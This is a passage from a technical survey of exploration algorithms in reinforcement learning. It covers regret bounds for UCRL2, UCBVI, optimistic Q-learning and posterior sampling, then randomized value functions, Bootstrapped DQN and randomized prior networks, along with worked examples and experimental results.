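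The guarantee depends on how many steps it takes to travel between states. For each pair of states, the fastest policy takes some average number of steps to get from the first to the second. The diameter D is the largest of these averages. The four-state chain has a diameter of 3. If each move right succeeds only half the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it is, the diameter is 6.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 after T steps is at most

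34 · D · S · √(A · T · ln(T/δ))

The benchmark here is the best long-run average reward. After n visits to a state-action pair, the error in its estimates is of order 1/√n, and summing 1/√n over the visits gives about 2√n. The total over all SA pairs is largest when the agent visits them equally often, and this total gives the bound its factor of √(SAT), up to a constant.

A mistaken transition probability matters only because some next states are worth more than others. Their values differ by at most D, since an agent in the worse state could reach the better one in D steps on average and miss at most 1 unit of reward per step. The agent also has to estimate S probabilities for each action, so their total error is of order √(S/n), which adds a factor of √S. Multiplying D, √S and √(SAT) gives DS√(AT). The agent changes its plan only when a count doubles, because each change can lose up to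 D in reward. This rule limits the number of plans to about SA times a logarithm of T.

Jaksch and colleagues also prove that, when T is at least DSA, every algorithm has expected regret of at least 0.015 · √(DSAT) on some MDP. A comparison with bandits explains the √(DSAT) form. If each decision determines the rewards for the next D steps, then T steps contain T/D decisions, each affecting up to D in total reward. A bandit problem with SA arms and T/D such decisions has regret on the order of D · √(SA · T/D) = √(DSAT).

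The two bounds differ by a factor of √(DS), apart from constants and logarithms. The constants matter too, because on the four-state chain with δ = 0.05, the upper bound is larger than T, the most the agent could lose, until about 6.2 million steps.

### UCBVI: bonuses on values

Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, removed the excess for environments that reset after every H steps. Their algorithm, UCBVI, does not search over a set of MDPs. Before each episode, it works backwards from the last step and computes

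Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + average of V(s′) + bonus

where V(s′) is the optimistic value of the next state, and the average uses the observed frequencies. UCBVI caps the result at H, which is the most an episode can pay, and gives any action the agent has never tried the value H. This value travels backwards as the 10 did in the chain.

The simpler form of UCBVI uses a bonus of 7HL/√n, where L is a logarithm. Its regret is of order H√(SAT), whereas the earlier analysis of UCRL2 gave HS√(AT) in this setting. The bound improves by a factor of √S because the agent needs an accurate estimate of only one number per action, the average value of the next state, rather than of every transition probability. If the optimal values are fixed, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in that average by about H/√n, however many next states there are. The optimal values are unknown, but Azar and colleagues show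 that using the agent's own estimates adds only a term that does not grow with T, apart from logarithms.

The second form removes another factor of √H by replacing the range H in the bonus with the observed variance of the next state's value. Suppose an episode has H = 100 steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. At any single step, the value of the next state could vary between 0 and 100, with a standard deviation of up to 50. This can't happen at every step, because the variances along an episode add up to the variance of the whole return, which is at most 100²/4 = 2,500. The average variance per step is therefore at most 25, a standard deviation of 5. Bonuses based on variance can then be about a tenth as large, and in general they can be smaller by a factor of √H.

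If the variance used in the bonus is too small, the agent could stop being optimistic, so the algorithm adds a term to guard against this. The algorithm's regret is of order √(HSAT) once T is at least about H³S³A, and no algorithm can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors.

### When transitions depend on the step

Azar and colleagues assume that an action in a given state has the same effects at every step of the episode. If the effects can change from step to step, the agent must learn them separately for each of the H steps. The best possible worst-case regret over K episodes, called the minimax rate, then rises from √(SAH²K) to √(SAH³K).

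Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, prove this lower bound with an environment that contains a bandit problem. The agent begins in a waiting state and can choose when to leave. It then walks down a tree to one of many end points, where it takes one more action. From there it moves to either a good state or a bad state, where it stays until the episode ends. Only the good state gives reward, 1 per step from a fixed time onwards, and that time is late enough that the agent loses nothing by waiting. Both states are equally likely, except that one action at one end point at one time gives a slightly higher chance of the good state. There are on the order of HSA combinations of time, end point and action to test, and the difference in total reward between the two states is of order H. K plays of a bandit with that many arms give a regret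 of H · √(HSAK), which equals √(SAH³K).

### Optimistic Q-learning

UCRL2 and UCBVI store a transition model with up to S²A entries, or S²AH if transitions depend on the step. Q-learning stores only the values. Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, showed that it can explore efficiently without a model. Their agent keeps a separate table for each step of the episode, starts every entry at H and always takes the action with the highest value. At the t-th visit to an entry, the agent makes the update

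Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + V(s′) + b ]

where the bonus b is of order √(H³/t), apart from a logarithm, and the step size α is (H + 1)/(H + t).

The step size is crucial. With a step size of 1/t, the estimate is a plain average of all the updates, including early ones that used very inaccurate values for the next state. If H is 10 and the agent has made 100 updates, the first 50 still carry half the weight. With the step size that Jin and colleagues use, they carry less than 0.1%. Their step size also limits how much errors grow as they pass back through the episode. Each step multiplies the errors by at most 1 + 1/H, so over H steps they grow by less than a factor of e, or about 2.7. Earlier analyses had required a number of samples exponential in H.

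The regret of this algorithm is of order √(SAH⁵K). A bonus based on variance reduces it to √(SAH⁴K), which is still a factor of √H above the minimax rate. Domingues and colleagues write that optimistic Q-learning matches their lower bound. However, they use T for the number of episodes, while Jin and colleagues use it for the number of steps, so the same expression stands for two different rates.

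### How closely algorithms match the minimax rate

Later algorithms closed this gap, but at first only for very large numbers of episodes. *Breaking the Sample Complexity Barrier to Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents Q-EarlySettled-Advantage, a form of Q-learning that reaches the minimax rate much sooner than UCB-Adv, an earlier model-free method. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) then proved in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* that a modified version of MVP, an optimistic model-based algorithm, matches the rate for every K. The table gives the number of episodes after which each guarantee reaches the minimax rate, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

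| Algorithm | Uses a transition model | Episodes needed | For S = 20, A = 2, H = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCBVI | Yes | S³AH³ | 130 million |
| UCB-Adv | No | S⁶A⁴H²⁷ | 10⁴⁴ |
| MVP, original analysis | Yes | S³AH | 320,000 |
| Q-EarlySettled-Advantage | No | SAH⁹ | 20 trillion |
| MVP, modified | Yes | Any number | Any number |

The earlier proofs for model-based algorithms needed so much data partly because the number of transition probabilities grows with S². Zhang and colleagues analysed the algorithm while most of those probabilities are still poorly known. Their result settles how worst-case regret depends on S, A, H and K, up to logarithmic factors. The review *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) also reports that several recent algorithms match the lower bound.

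However, the logarithms are large. The bound from Zhang and colleagues includes ln(SAHK/δ) raised to the power 5/2, which multiplies the bound by about 2,700 for the example in the table, with a million episodes and δ = 0.05. The result far exceeds HK, the total reward available, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful at that point. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms often do much better in practice than their worst-case guarantees. They also prove that the same algorithm has much lower regret when the environment is nearly deterministic.

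Miskala-Dinç and Prins (2026), in *ReversedQ*, tested how much the caution needed for a proof costs in practice. They started from RandomizedQ, a form of Q-learning that replaces bonuses with random variation in the updates and has a regret bound of order √(SAH⁵K). They made three changes:

- The agent updates its values after the episode, from the last step to the first, so that a reward at the end can affect the whole route at once.
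- It uses new data immediately and no longer resets its exploratory estimates from time to time.
- Its initial values equal the largest reward still possible, where RandomizedQ starts at twice that amount.

Scores range from 0% for random play to 100% for the optimal policy. In a "combination lock", where one wrong action ruins the rest of the episode, the changes to RandomizedQ raised the score from 9.5% to 78.8%. In a chain of 20 states, they raised it from 21.8% to 61.8%. Lowering the initial values alone raised the score to about 47% in both environments. Backward updates alone doubled the score in each, while the changes to the timing of updates and resets helped only in the lock. Both environments are small, the new version was compared only with RandomizedQ, and the paper gives no regret bound for the new version. The experiments still suggest that much of RandomizedQ's exploration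 was unnecessary in these environments.

### Resets or a way back

The regret bounds in this section require either a reset after each episode or a path back from every state. To see why, suppose an agent's first action takes it through one of two doors, and it can never go back. Every step behind one door gives a reward of 1, and every step behind the other gives a reward of 0. An agent that can't tell the doors apart must choose one of them with probability at least 1/2. If that door is the one with no reward, the agent's expected regret is at least T/2. No algorithm can avoid this, because the agent learns which door is better only after choosing.

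UCRL2 excludes this case by requiring a finite diameter D. With two doors and no way back, D is infinite and the bound is meaningless. D is also infinite if the agent can't reach some state, even though such a state is harmless. Jaksch and colleagues describe a later algorithm, REGAL, which allows unreachable states by replacing D with a smaller quantity. But the agent needs to know an upper bound on that quantity to get the best guarantee.

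UCBVI and optimistic Q-learning rely on resets, so an agent that picks the wrong door loses at most H in reward and can try the other door in the next episode. H plays roughly the same role in their bounds as D does in UCRL2's.

E³ and R-MAX need no resets, but their guarantees mean less when the agent can't return to states it has left. Brafman and Tennenholtz compare the agent's performance with the value it could obtain from the worst starting state. They consider their results mainly relevant to environments where every state stays reachable under any fixed policy. For discounted rewards, Kearns and Singh require only that the agent end up with a policy that is nearly optimal from its current state. An agent can meet this standard even after a mistake that permanently reduces the reward it can obtain.

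### When states hardly ever repeat

All these algorithms learn about a state by returning to it. A picture of 10 by 10 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰. If the picture includes a clock that never shows the same time twice, the agent never returns to a state, so its counts are all 0 or 1. In R-MAX's model, every action the agent considers then leads to the maximum reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer one over another. Kearns and Singh already warned that their results did not cover state spaces too large for a table.

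When K is less than SAH, the lower bound is of order HK, so even with a better bonus, an agent can lose a constant fraction of all the available reward in the worst case. In those worst cases, the agent learns nothing about other states from what it observes in one. In practice, though, pictures that differ only in the time on a clock usually call for the same action. To use that fact, the agent has to measure how similar a new state is to earlier ones. Linear bandit methods do this by replacing 1/n with φᵀΣ⁻¹φ, while pseudo-counts estimate how familiar a state is from a model of the states seen so far.

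## Posterior sampling of whole environments

Optimistic algorithms plan for the most favourable environment consistent with the data. Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) instead draws one environment at random from the agent's beliefs and plans for that one. It extends Thompson's rule from single actions to whole MDPs. *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning* (Strens, 2000) proposed the method under the name "Bayesian DP", where DP stands for dynamic programming. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) proved the first regret bound for it.

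### The algorithm

The agent needs a belief about where each action leads. The usual choice is a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. It has one number α for each possible next state, and the expected probability of a state is its α divided by the sum of all the αs. Each time the agent observes a transition, it adds 1 to the α of the state that followed.

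Suppose an action can lead to three states and the agent starts with a Dirichlet(1, 1, 1) prior, under which all combinations of probabilities are equally likely. It takes the action nine times and reaches the first state seven times, the second twice and the third never. Its belief is now Dirichlet(8, 3, 1), with expected probabilities of 0.67, 0.25 and 0.08. In about 9% of draws from this belief, the third state still has a probability above 0.2. If that state might be valuable, some draws will make the action look worth another try.

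Before the first episode, the agent has such a belief for every state and action, and another about every mean reward. In each episode it then does the following:

1. It draws transition probabilities and a mean reward for every state and action. Together these form one complete MDP.
2. It computes the optimal policy for this MDP, working backwards from the last step.
3. It follows that policy until the episode ends.
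4. It updates its beliefs with the transitions and rewards it observed.

Strens used a variant of the Dirichlet belief that allows at most one next state the agent hasn't yet seen. He tested it on a five-state chain in which the agent's action has the opposite effect 20% of the time. An optimal policy earns about 3,677 per 1,000 steps. In its first 1,000 steps, posterior sampling earned 3,158, compared with 2,855 for a model-based agent that sometimes took its least-tried action and 1,594 for Q-learning with occasional random actions. In a 264-state maze, posterior sampling earned only 750 over the first 20,000 steps, against 1,508 for the least-tried-action rule, but it was slightly ahead in the eighth block of 20,000 steps, with 1,864 against 1,856.

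### Why the agent keeps one sample

In the deep-sea problem, suppose the agent knows how the boat moves but not whether the chest holds a treasure or a bomb. Half of the environments it samples from its posterior contain a treasure. If it samples once per episode, it sails to the chest in half the episodes, so it needs two episodes on average to find out what is inside. If it sampled again at every step, it would turn away at the first sample that contained a bomb. It would then reach the chest with probability 2 to the power −N, the same as if it chose each action by tossing a coin.

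An earlier Bayesian method by Dearden and colleagues resampled as often as possible. Strens argued that keeping a hypothesis for several steps lets the agent test it through a coherent course of action. An exploratory plan can therefore last only as long as the agent keeps the sample. But the agent ignores what it learns until the next draw, which matters when episodes are long. In the maze, where an agent might never return to the start, Strens also drew a new sample every 24 steps. For environments without resets, Osband and colleagues borrowed a rule from UCRL2 and drew a new MDP whenever the number of visits to some state and action had doubled.

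### The optimal values cancel

The regret analysis assumes that the true MDP, M\*, is drawn at random from the agent's prior. Before episode k, the agent samples an MDP, Mₖ, from its posterior. Given the history, M\* and Mₖ therefore have the same distribution, just as the best action and the chosen action do in Thompson sampling. Any quantity then has the same expected value whether it is computed from M\* or Mₖ.

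Write V(M, π) for the expected return of policy π in M. Let π\* be the optimal policy for M\*, and πₖ the optimal policy for Mₖ, which the agent follows. The regret in episode k is

V(M\*, π\*) − V(M\*, πₖ) = [V(M\*, π\*) − V(Mₖ, πₖ)] + [V(Mₖ, πₖ) − V(M\*, πₖ)]

The first bracket is the optimal value of the true MDP minus that of the sampled MDP, and its expectation is zero. The second bracket is the value of the agent's policy in the sampled MDP minus its value in the true MDP.

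A one-step episode shows how this works. Action A always pays 0.5, and action B either always pays 0 or always pays 1, with equal odds. The expected optimal value is 0.75 in both the true and the sampled MDP. In half of the sampled MDPs, B pays 1, so the agent takes B and expects 1, but B's true expected reward is 0.5. In the other half, the agent takes A and gets the 0.5 it expects. The gap between what the agent expects and what it earns averages 0.25, which is also the expected regret, since the agent earns 0.5 on average when 0.75 was possible.

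The step is useful because π\* has disappeared. The agent doesn't know π\* and may have little data about the states it visits, but it collects data wherever πₖ takes it. Osband and colleagues apply the Bellman equation repeatedly to the second bracket and turn it into a sum of errors along the path that the agent really follows. Each step contributes an error in the reward and an error in the transition probabilities, which is

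(Pₖ − P\*) Vₖ

Here Pₖ and P\* are the next-state probabilities in the sampled and the true MDP, and Vₖ lists the optimal values of the next states in the sampled MDP. The product is the difference between the averages of Vₖ under Pₖ and P\*. As the agent revisits a state and action, its beliefs narrow and these errors shrink. Osband and colleagues use confidence sets like those of UCRL2 to bound the total by order HS√(AT) for any prior. The sets appear only in the proof, as with Thompson sampling in bandits.

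They also compared the two algorithms over 10,000 steps. In RiverSwim, an agent swims along a chain of six states. Swimming with the current leads to a small reward, and swimming against it often fails but leads to a much larger one. With resets every 20 steps, PSRL had a regret of 69 and UCRL2 a regret of 1,260. Without resets, the figures were 106 and 3,640. In random MDPs with ten states and five actions, UCRL2 had about six times the regret of PSRL with resets and 15 times without. PSRL had an advantage in the random MDPs because they were drawn from its prior, but RiverSwim was not drawn from that prior.

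### Average regret and worst-case regret

The 2013 theorem bounds Bayesian regret, which is regret averaged over the prior. A worst-case bound implies the same bound on Bayesian regret for every prior, but not the reverse. If the Bayesian regret is 100 and a group of difficult MDPs has prior probability 0.01, the average regret within that group could be as high as 10,000. Osband and colleagues show that, within any group with positive prior probability, regret divided by T^α tends to zero in probability for every α > 1/2. But a Dirichlet prior gives each individual MDP probability zero, so this result gives no guarantee for any particular environment.

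### The case against optimism

*Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) first shows that PSRL loses little by not being optimistic. If an optimistic algorithm selects one MDP from a set of plausible ones and has a regret bound proved in the standard way, the Bayesian regret of PSRL is at most about twice that bound. This holds even for optimistic algorithms that nobody has designed yet or that would be too slow to run.

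They then argue that practical optimistic algorithms do worse than posterior sampling because they treat each state separately. Suppose an agent knows that an action leads to one of 100 states with equal probability, but its estimate of each state's reward has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The action's value is the average of the 100 rewards. Because the errors partly cancel, the standard deviation of this average is only 0.01. An agent that raises every reward by two standard deviations raises the average by 0.2, which is 20 standard deviations of the average. The raised rewards are implausible in combination, even though each is plausible on its own. In a draw from the posterior, some rewards are too high and others too low, so the sampled value is usually within about 0.02 of the estimate.

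Osband and Van Roy describe this geometrically. Separate intervals for S quantities form a box, while the jointly plausible values form an ellipse inside it, and the corner of the box is too far out by a factor of about √S. A similar effect across the H steps of an episode contributes another factor of √H. They suspected that no practical algorithm could optimise over the ellipse, because the corresponding problem for linear bandits can be NP-hard.

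In "Why Is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?", Osband and Van Roy lowered the bound on PSRL's Bayesian regret to order H√(SAT) for priors with an independent Dirichlet belief about each state and action. They conjectured that the true rate was √(HSAT). To test this, they used chains of N states, with N up to 100 and episodes of N steps, in which only an agent that always moves right has a positive expected reward. They compared UCRL2, PSRL and "Gaussian PSRL", which adds normal noise to each Q-value instead of drawing transition probabilities. They ran each algorithm with ten random seeds for up to ten million episodes, and measured learning time as the number of episodes until the average regret per episode fell to 0.1.

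If regret grows as HS√(AT), H√(SAT) or √(HSAT), the learning time on a chain of length N should grow as N⁵, N⁴ or N³. The measured times closely matched N⁵ for UCRL2, N⁴ for Gaussian PSRL and N³ for PSRL. Doubling the length of the chain therefore multiplies the learning time of UCRL2 by about 32 and that of PSRL by about 8. PSRL found the optimal policy with every seed at every length, although the chain is far from typical of the algorithm's prior.

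Shrinking UCRL2's confidence sets to as little as a hundredth of their size sometimes helped, but it did not change how learning time grew with N, and with the smallest sets UCRL2 never learned on some seeds. Another optimistic algorithm, BOLT, performed almost as well as PSRL on the chain, but it needs S times as much computation and can stop exploring too early in very random environments.

### The optimists' reply

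Azar, Osband and Munos published UCBVI, an optimistic algorithm, in 2017. It reaches the minimax rate for large T and, like PSRL, plans with one backward pass per episode. This is evidence against the suspicion that optimistic algorithms would need an impractical amount of computation to match PSRL, at least in rate. UCBVI also gave optimism the stronger theory, because its guarantee holds for each individual MDP and was a factor of √H better than the best guarantee for PSRL.

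PSRL has compared better in experiments than in theory. Osband and Van Roy's tests did not include UCBVI, but Moradipari, Pedramfar and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Bayesian Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling in Reinforcement Learning*, cite a 2022 comparison in which PSRL outperformed two versions of it. Miskala-Dinç and Prins also say the bonuses in such algorithms are often too conservative in practice. These results don't contradict the theory, because two algorithms with the same rate can differ by a large constant factor.

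### The minimax proof of 2026

The theoretical gap remained for nine years. The factor-of-two theorem doesn't extend UCBVI's bound to PSRL, because UCBVI's optimistic values need not be the optimal values of any single MDP. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026) closed the gap for environments whose transition probabilities can change from step to step, by proving that unmodified PSRL has Bayesian regret of order √(SAH³K) under any prior. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

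| Analysis | Transition probabilities | Prior | Bayesian regret | Factor above minimax rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osband and colleagues | Same at every step | Any | S√(AH³K) | √(SH) |
| Osband and Van Roy | Same at every step | Independent Dirichlet | √(SAH³K) | √H |
| Moradipari and colleagues | Can change with the step | Independent across steps, with further conditions | λH√(SAK) + T₀ | Up to √H |
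| Goo and Hong | Can change with the step | Any | √(SAH³K) | None |

The second and fourth rows have the same formula but different benchmarks. When transition probabilities stay the same, the minimax rate is √(SAH²K), so Goo and Hong's main theorem does not by itself establish the 2017 conjecture.

The third row comes from a different approach, which relates regret to the information each episode provides. Hao and Lattimore had claimed such a bound in 2022. They grouped the possible MDPs so that a policy optimal for one member of a group is nearly optimal for the others. The agent then only has to learn which group contains the true MDP, and the proof replaces the true MDP with a simpler surrogate that depends on the group. Moradipari and colleagues found that the lemma used to construct the surrogates did not apply, so they constructed them by solving a minimisation problem instead. They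 also improved the bound, and in their version λ measures how much optimal values differ between states and is at most H + 1.

However, they assume that almost every optimal policy has a chance of visiting almost every state and action at every step. The deep-sea problem violates this assumption because its optimal policy follows either the diagonal or a route that avoids the diagonal. The term T₀ doesn't grow with the number of episodes, but Moradipari and colleagues warn that it can be the largest part of the bound in practice.

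The main difficulty for Goo and Hong was the transition error (Pₖ − P\*)Vₖ. If the values were fixed in advance, the number of next states would hardly matter, as in the analysis of UCBVI. But Vₖ comes from the same random draw as Pₖ, so it may be high exactly where Pₖ is wrong. A bound that allows for every possible list of values costs a factor of √S. Goo and Hong therefore insert p̂, the frequencies with which the next states have actually occurred, and split the error into three parts:

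(Pₖ − P\*)Vₖ = (Pₖ − p̂)Vₖ + (p̂ − P\*)V\* + (p̂ − P\*)(Vₖ − V\*)

where V\* lists the optimal values in the true MDP.

The middle part on the right is the easiest. For a given true MDP, V\* is fixed, so its average over the observed next states is close to its true expectation. The first part, (Pₖ − p̂)Vₖ, is the corresponding difference for the sampled MDP, between the average it predicts for its own value function Vₖ and the average in the data. Goo and Hong define a test, based on the history, that any MDP can pass or fail. The true MDP almost always passes. The sampled MDP has the same distribution as the true one given the history, so it passes with the same probability.

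In the last part, Vₖ − V\* depends on the data, so the bound does have the extra factor of √S, but this part shrinks as the sampled values approach the true ones. Goo and Hong show that, summed over an episode, the variances of Vₖ − V\* at the next state are at most 2H times the sum of that episode's expected one-step errors and its regret. If they had bounded the variances of Vₖ and V\* separately, each could have contributed about H² per episode, however much the agent had learned, and the factor of √S would have stayed in the main term.

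Regret now appears on both sides of the inequality. In simplified form, the total regret x satisfies x ≤ a + √(cx), where a is the main term and c does not grow with K, apart from logarithms. Since √(cx) is at most (c + x)/2, it follows that x ≤ 2a + c. The final bound is of order

√(SAH³K) + S²AH²

again without logarithms. The first term is the larger one once K exceeds S³AH, the same threshold as in the original analysis of MVP. The modified MVP has no such initial cost.

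Allowing any prior matters because real environments have structure. In a chain where the same action is correct in every state, an agent whose prior includes this fact can learn about the whole chain from one move. Independent Dirichlet beliefs can't represent this, and the sharper bounds before 2026 excluded priors that link all parts of the MDP. The theorem shows that such links never make the rate worse than minimax, but not how much they help. It also bounds only Bayesian regret, which assumes that the environment is drawn from the agent's prior, so it doesn't cover an agent whose prior is wrong.

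### Variants with added optimism

To get guarantees for each individual MDP, several researchers have added optimism to posterior sampling. A single draw may well undervalue the best policy, and in an unfavourable environment this could happen for many episodes in a row. But if each draw has at least a 10% chance of being optimistic about an action, the best of 44 draws will be optimistic more than 99% of the time.

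BOSS, an early algorithm of this kind, samples many MDPs and combines them into one optimistic MDP. In 2017, Agrawal and Jia used several draws from a widened posterior. OPSRL, from *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Few Samples and Tight Guarantees* (2022), needs only a logarithmic number of draws and reaches the minimax rate for individual MDPs. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* also lists SOS-PSRL and Bayes-UCBVI. Bayes-UCBVI replaces random draws with a high quantile of the posterior, so it resembles a confidence-bound method.

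*OPSRL-SSP* (Xu, Wei and Chen, 2026) extends OPSRL to tasks in which the agent must reach a goal at the lowest cost and an episode has no fixed length. The agent adds a fictitious next state with a very favourable value to each Dirichlet belief. It then divides all the α's by the same factor, which makes the draws more varied without changing the expected probabilities. For each action, it plans with the most favourable of several draws. The regret matches the lower bound for such tasks up to logarithms, apart from a term that does not grow with the number of episodes. An earlier bound for ordinary posterior sampling was higher by a factor of √S.

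The extra optimism has brought little visible improvement in experiments. Osband and Van Roy found that, on their chain, several samples gave almost the same results as one but required more computation. Earlier tests had favoured several samples, but Osband and Van Roy point out that the single-sample agent in those tests drew a new MDP at every step. Xu and colleagues report that their method is competitive with ordinary posterior sampling, which suggests that the optimism is useful mainly for the proof.

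### Exact beliefs and exact planning

The theorems for PSRL assume that the agent can draw from its exact posterior and find the exact optimal policy for the MDP it draws. With independent Dirichlet beliefs, drawing from the posterior is easy because the agent only has to add up counts to update it. With other priors, it can be very hard. If a robot's unknown weight affects every transition, for example, observing one transition changes the belief about all the others, and there may be no formula for the posterior. Osband and colleagues suggest simulation methods such as Metropolis–Hastings, which produce approximate draws. Goo and Hong leave both approximate beliefs and approximate planning to future work.

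Exact planning takes about HS²A multiplications per episode. With two actions, that is 16,000 for 20 states and 20 steps, but 20 billion for 10,000 states and 100 steps. A table of states is useless when the states are pictures. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (2026) replaces the table with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, and proves that regret still grows more slowly than T even when the state space is unbounded. For Atari games, Moradipari and colleagues cite a 2023 version of posterior sampling built on deep learning. It was competitive with a leading model-based method, but the regret bounds for exact PSRL do not apply to it.

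## Randomised value functions and bootstrapped networks

PSRL samples an environment from the agent's beliefs and then solves it. Both steps become impractical when the states are images, because the agent would need beliefs about models that predict images and would have to plan through such a model before every episode. Much of this effort would go into details that never affect a decision. To act, the agent only needs a Q-value for each action given the current image.

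*Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and Wen, 2014) therefore proposed drawing a Q function directly, called a randomised value function. The agent acts greedily on the drawn function for a whole episode, much as PSRL follows the optimal policy for one drawn environment.

### Randomised least-squares value iteration

Their algorithm, randomised least-squares value iteration (RLSVI), adds noise to a standard way of fitting Q-values. Suppose that Q(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀθ, with features φ and weights θ as in linear bandits. In the version that Osband and colleagues gave in 2017, the agent prepares for each episode as follows:

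1. It adds an independent normal draw with variance v to the reward of every transition it has stored, and it draws a random vector of prior weights.
2. Starting from Q = 0, it computes a target for every stored transition. The target is the noisy reward plus the highest current Q-value in the next state.
3. It fits new weights to the targets by least squares, with a penalty for moving away from the prior weights. These weights define the new Q.
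4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has done them H times, keeping the same noise throughout.

The agent then takes the action with the highest Q-value at each step of the episode and stores what it observes.

In ordinary linear regression with normal noise, refitting to noisy data in this way produces an exact draw from the posterior. The method doesn't require a formula for the posterior, so it can also be tried with a neural network, for which no usable formula exists. In RLSVI the draw is only approximate, because the targets depend on the agent's own estimates.

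When values are stored in a table with one weight per state and action and the penalty is negligible, each fitted value is the average of its noisy targets, so after n visits its noise has variance v/n. With v = 1, the standard deviation is 1 after one visit and 0.1 after a hundred. The bonus in an upper confidence bound shrinks at the same rate, but the noise can be negative, so only some draws are optimistic. For an action the agent has never tried, the variation comes entirely from the prior weights.

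Value updates also carry the noise back to earlier states. Suppose the agent knows every move in the four-state chain well except one action in state 4, which it has tried once. If the draw raises the value of that action, the next pass raises the target for moving right from state 3, and later passes carry the increase back to state 1. The agent then walks to state 4 to try the action again. Osband and colleagues call this deep exploration, because the agent follows a consistent plan over many steps to reach something informative. If it redrew the noise on every pass, high and low draws would partly cancel on the way back to state 1.

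In the tabular setting, Osband and colleagues prove a Bayesian regret bound of order H²√(SAK) when transition probabilities can change from step to step and the agent has independent Dirichlet priors. This is a factor of √H above the minimax rate. The proof uses noise with variance 3H². For H = 20, the standard deviation is about 35, although an episode's return cannot exceed 20. The theorem does not cover features shared between states.

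### The Atari benchmark

By 2015, the best-known results in reinforcement learning came from neural networks that played Atari games. The Arcade Learning Environment lets a program play dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console. DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) learned to play 49 of them from the screen. It takes the last four frames as input and outputs a Q-value for each action. It trains on random samples from a store of recent transitions and explores with epsilon-greedy actions. A standard run lasts 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play at 60 frames per second.

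Scores in different games are not comparable, so researchers usually report a human-normalised score:

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Random play therefore gets 0% and the human tester 100%. In Breakout, random play scores 1.7 and the human 30.5, so an agent that scores 855 gets about 2,960%. A few games like this can dominate an average, which is why many papers report the median.

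### Bootstrapped DQN

*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) brought randomised value functions to this benchmark. Refitting a large network to newly perturbed data before every episode would take too long, so the agent trains several Q functions in parallel and picks one at random to follow for each episode. In principle, each function trains on its own random part of the data, an idea taken from the statistical bootstrap. To save computation, ten functions share the layers that process the picture, and each has its own later layers, called a head.

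Each head computes its targets from its own estimate of the next state's value. If one head overestimates the value of a distant state, training passes the error back to that head's values for the actions leading there. In an episode that follows this head, the agent goes to that state and finds out what it is worth.

Osband and colleagues tested whether it mattered to follow one head for a whole episode by comparing agents with the same network design on chains of increasing length. One agent kept the same head throughout each episode, another picked a new head at every step, and a third took the action that most heads preferred. Only the first succeeded on long chains.

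On Atari, Bootstrapped DQN reached human-level scores about 30% faster on average than double DQN, a version of DQN with an improved target. Its best scores were no higher overall. In the paper's table of 49 games, it beats double DQN in 24, loses in 24 and ties in one, and its median human-normalised score works out at 154%, against 164% for double DQN. It did collect more reward while learning, scoring 0.41 against double DQN's 0.35 on a normalised measure of reward over the first 20 million frames in 14 games. A variant that let the heads change the shared layers faster scored 0.62, but it sometimes converged early to a worse policy.

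All ten heads trained on the same data in these runs, because using different data for each head had little effect in a test on Breakout and would have required more computation. The heads still differed because they had different random starting weights and separate targets. In Montezuma's Revenge, where hundreds of steps can separate one reward from the next, the agent reached the first key after 20 million frames, while DQN found no reward in 200 million. But the agent did not learn properly from this success, and its best score was 100, or 2% on the human-normalised scale.

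### When every network predicts zero

An ensemble can fail when every reward so far has been zero, because every random sample of the data then contains only zero rewards. All the networks learn to predict zero in the states the agent has visited, and because networks generalise, they tend to predict zero in states it hasn't visited too. Their predictions then match in those states, so the agent has no reason to go there.

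RLSVI avoids this through its random prior weights, which Bootstrapped DQN lacks. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put a prior back by adding a second network to each member k of the ensemble:

Qₖ(s, a) = fₖ(s, a) + β pₖ(s, a)

Training changes only fₖ. The prior network pₖ keeps its random starting weights forever, and β sets its scale.

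Suppose β = 1 and one member's prior network outputs −0.5 in a visited state and 0.3 in an unvisited one. If the true value of the visited state is 0, training moves f to 0.5 there. In the unvisited state, f might generalise to 0.4, so this member predicts 0.7 and the agent visits the state when it follows this member. Another member, with a different prior network, might predict −0.2 for the same state. Once the agent has enough data there, training cancels both priors and the disagreement disappears.

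For linear functions with normal noise, this method also gives exact posterior draws if training uses noisy targets and penalises the weights of f. A penalty for moving away from random starting weights, as in RLSVI, is equally correct in that case, but it gave little or no benefit in the experiments with neural networks. Osband and colleagues suggest that such a penalty only weakly affects the outputs of a large network.

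### The chain test

Their main test was a version of the deep-sea problem in which the chest always holds a treasure worth 1. The action that moves the agent right varies from square to square. The network's input identifies the current square but doesn't show which squares are alike, so learning to go right in one square doesn't help it do so in the next.

Osband and colleagues used 20 small networks on grids of up to N = 60, for at most 500,000 episodes. Only the ensemble with prior networks scaled to large grids. Its learning time grew roughly as N³, the same rate as PSRL's on the chain used to test it. An agent acting at random on the largest grid would need about 10¹⁸ episodes to reach the chest once.

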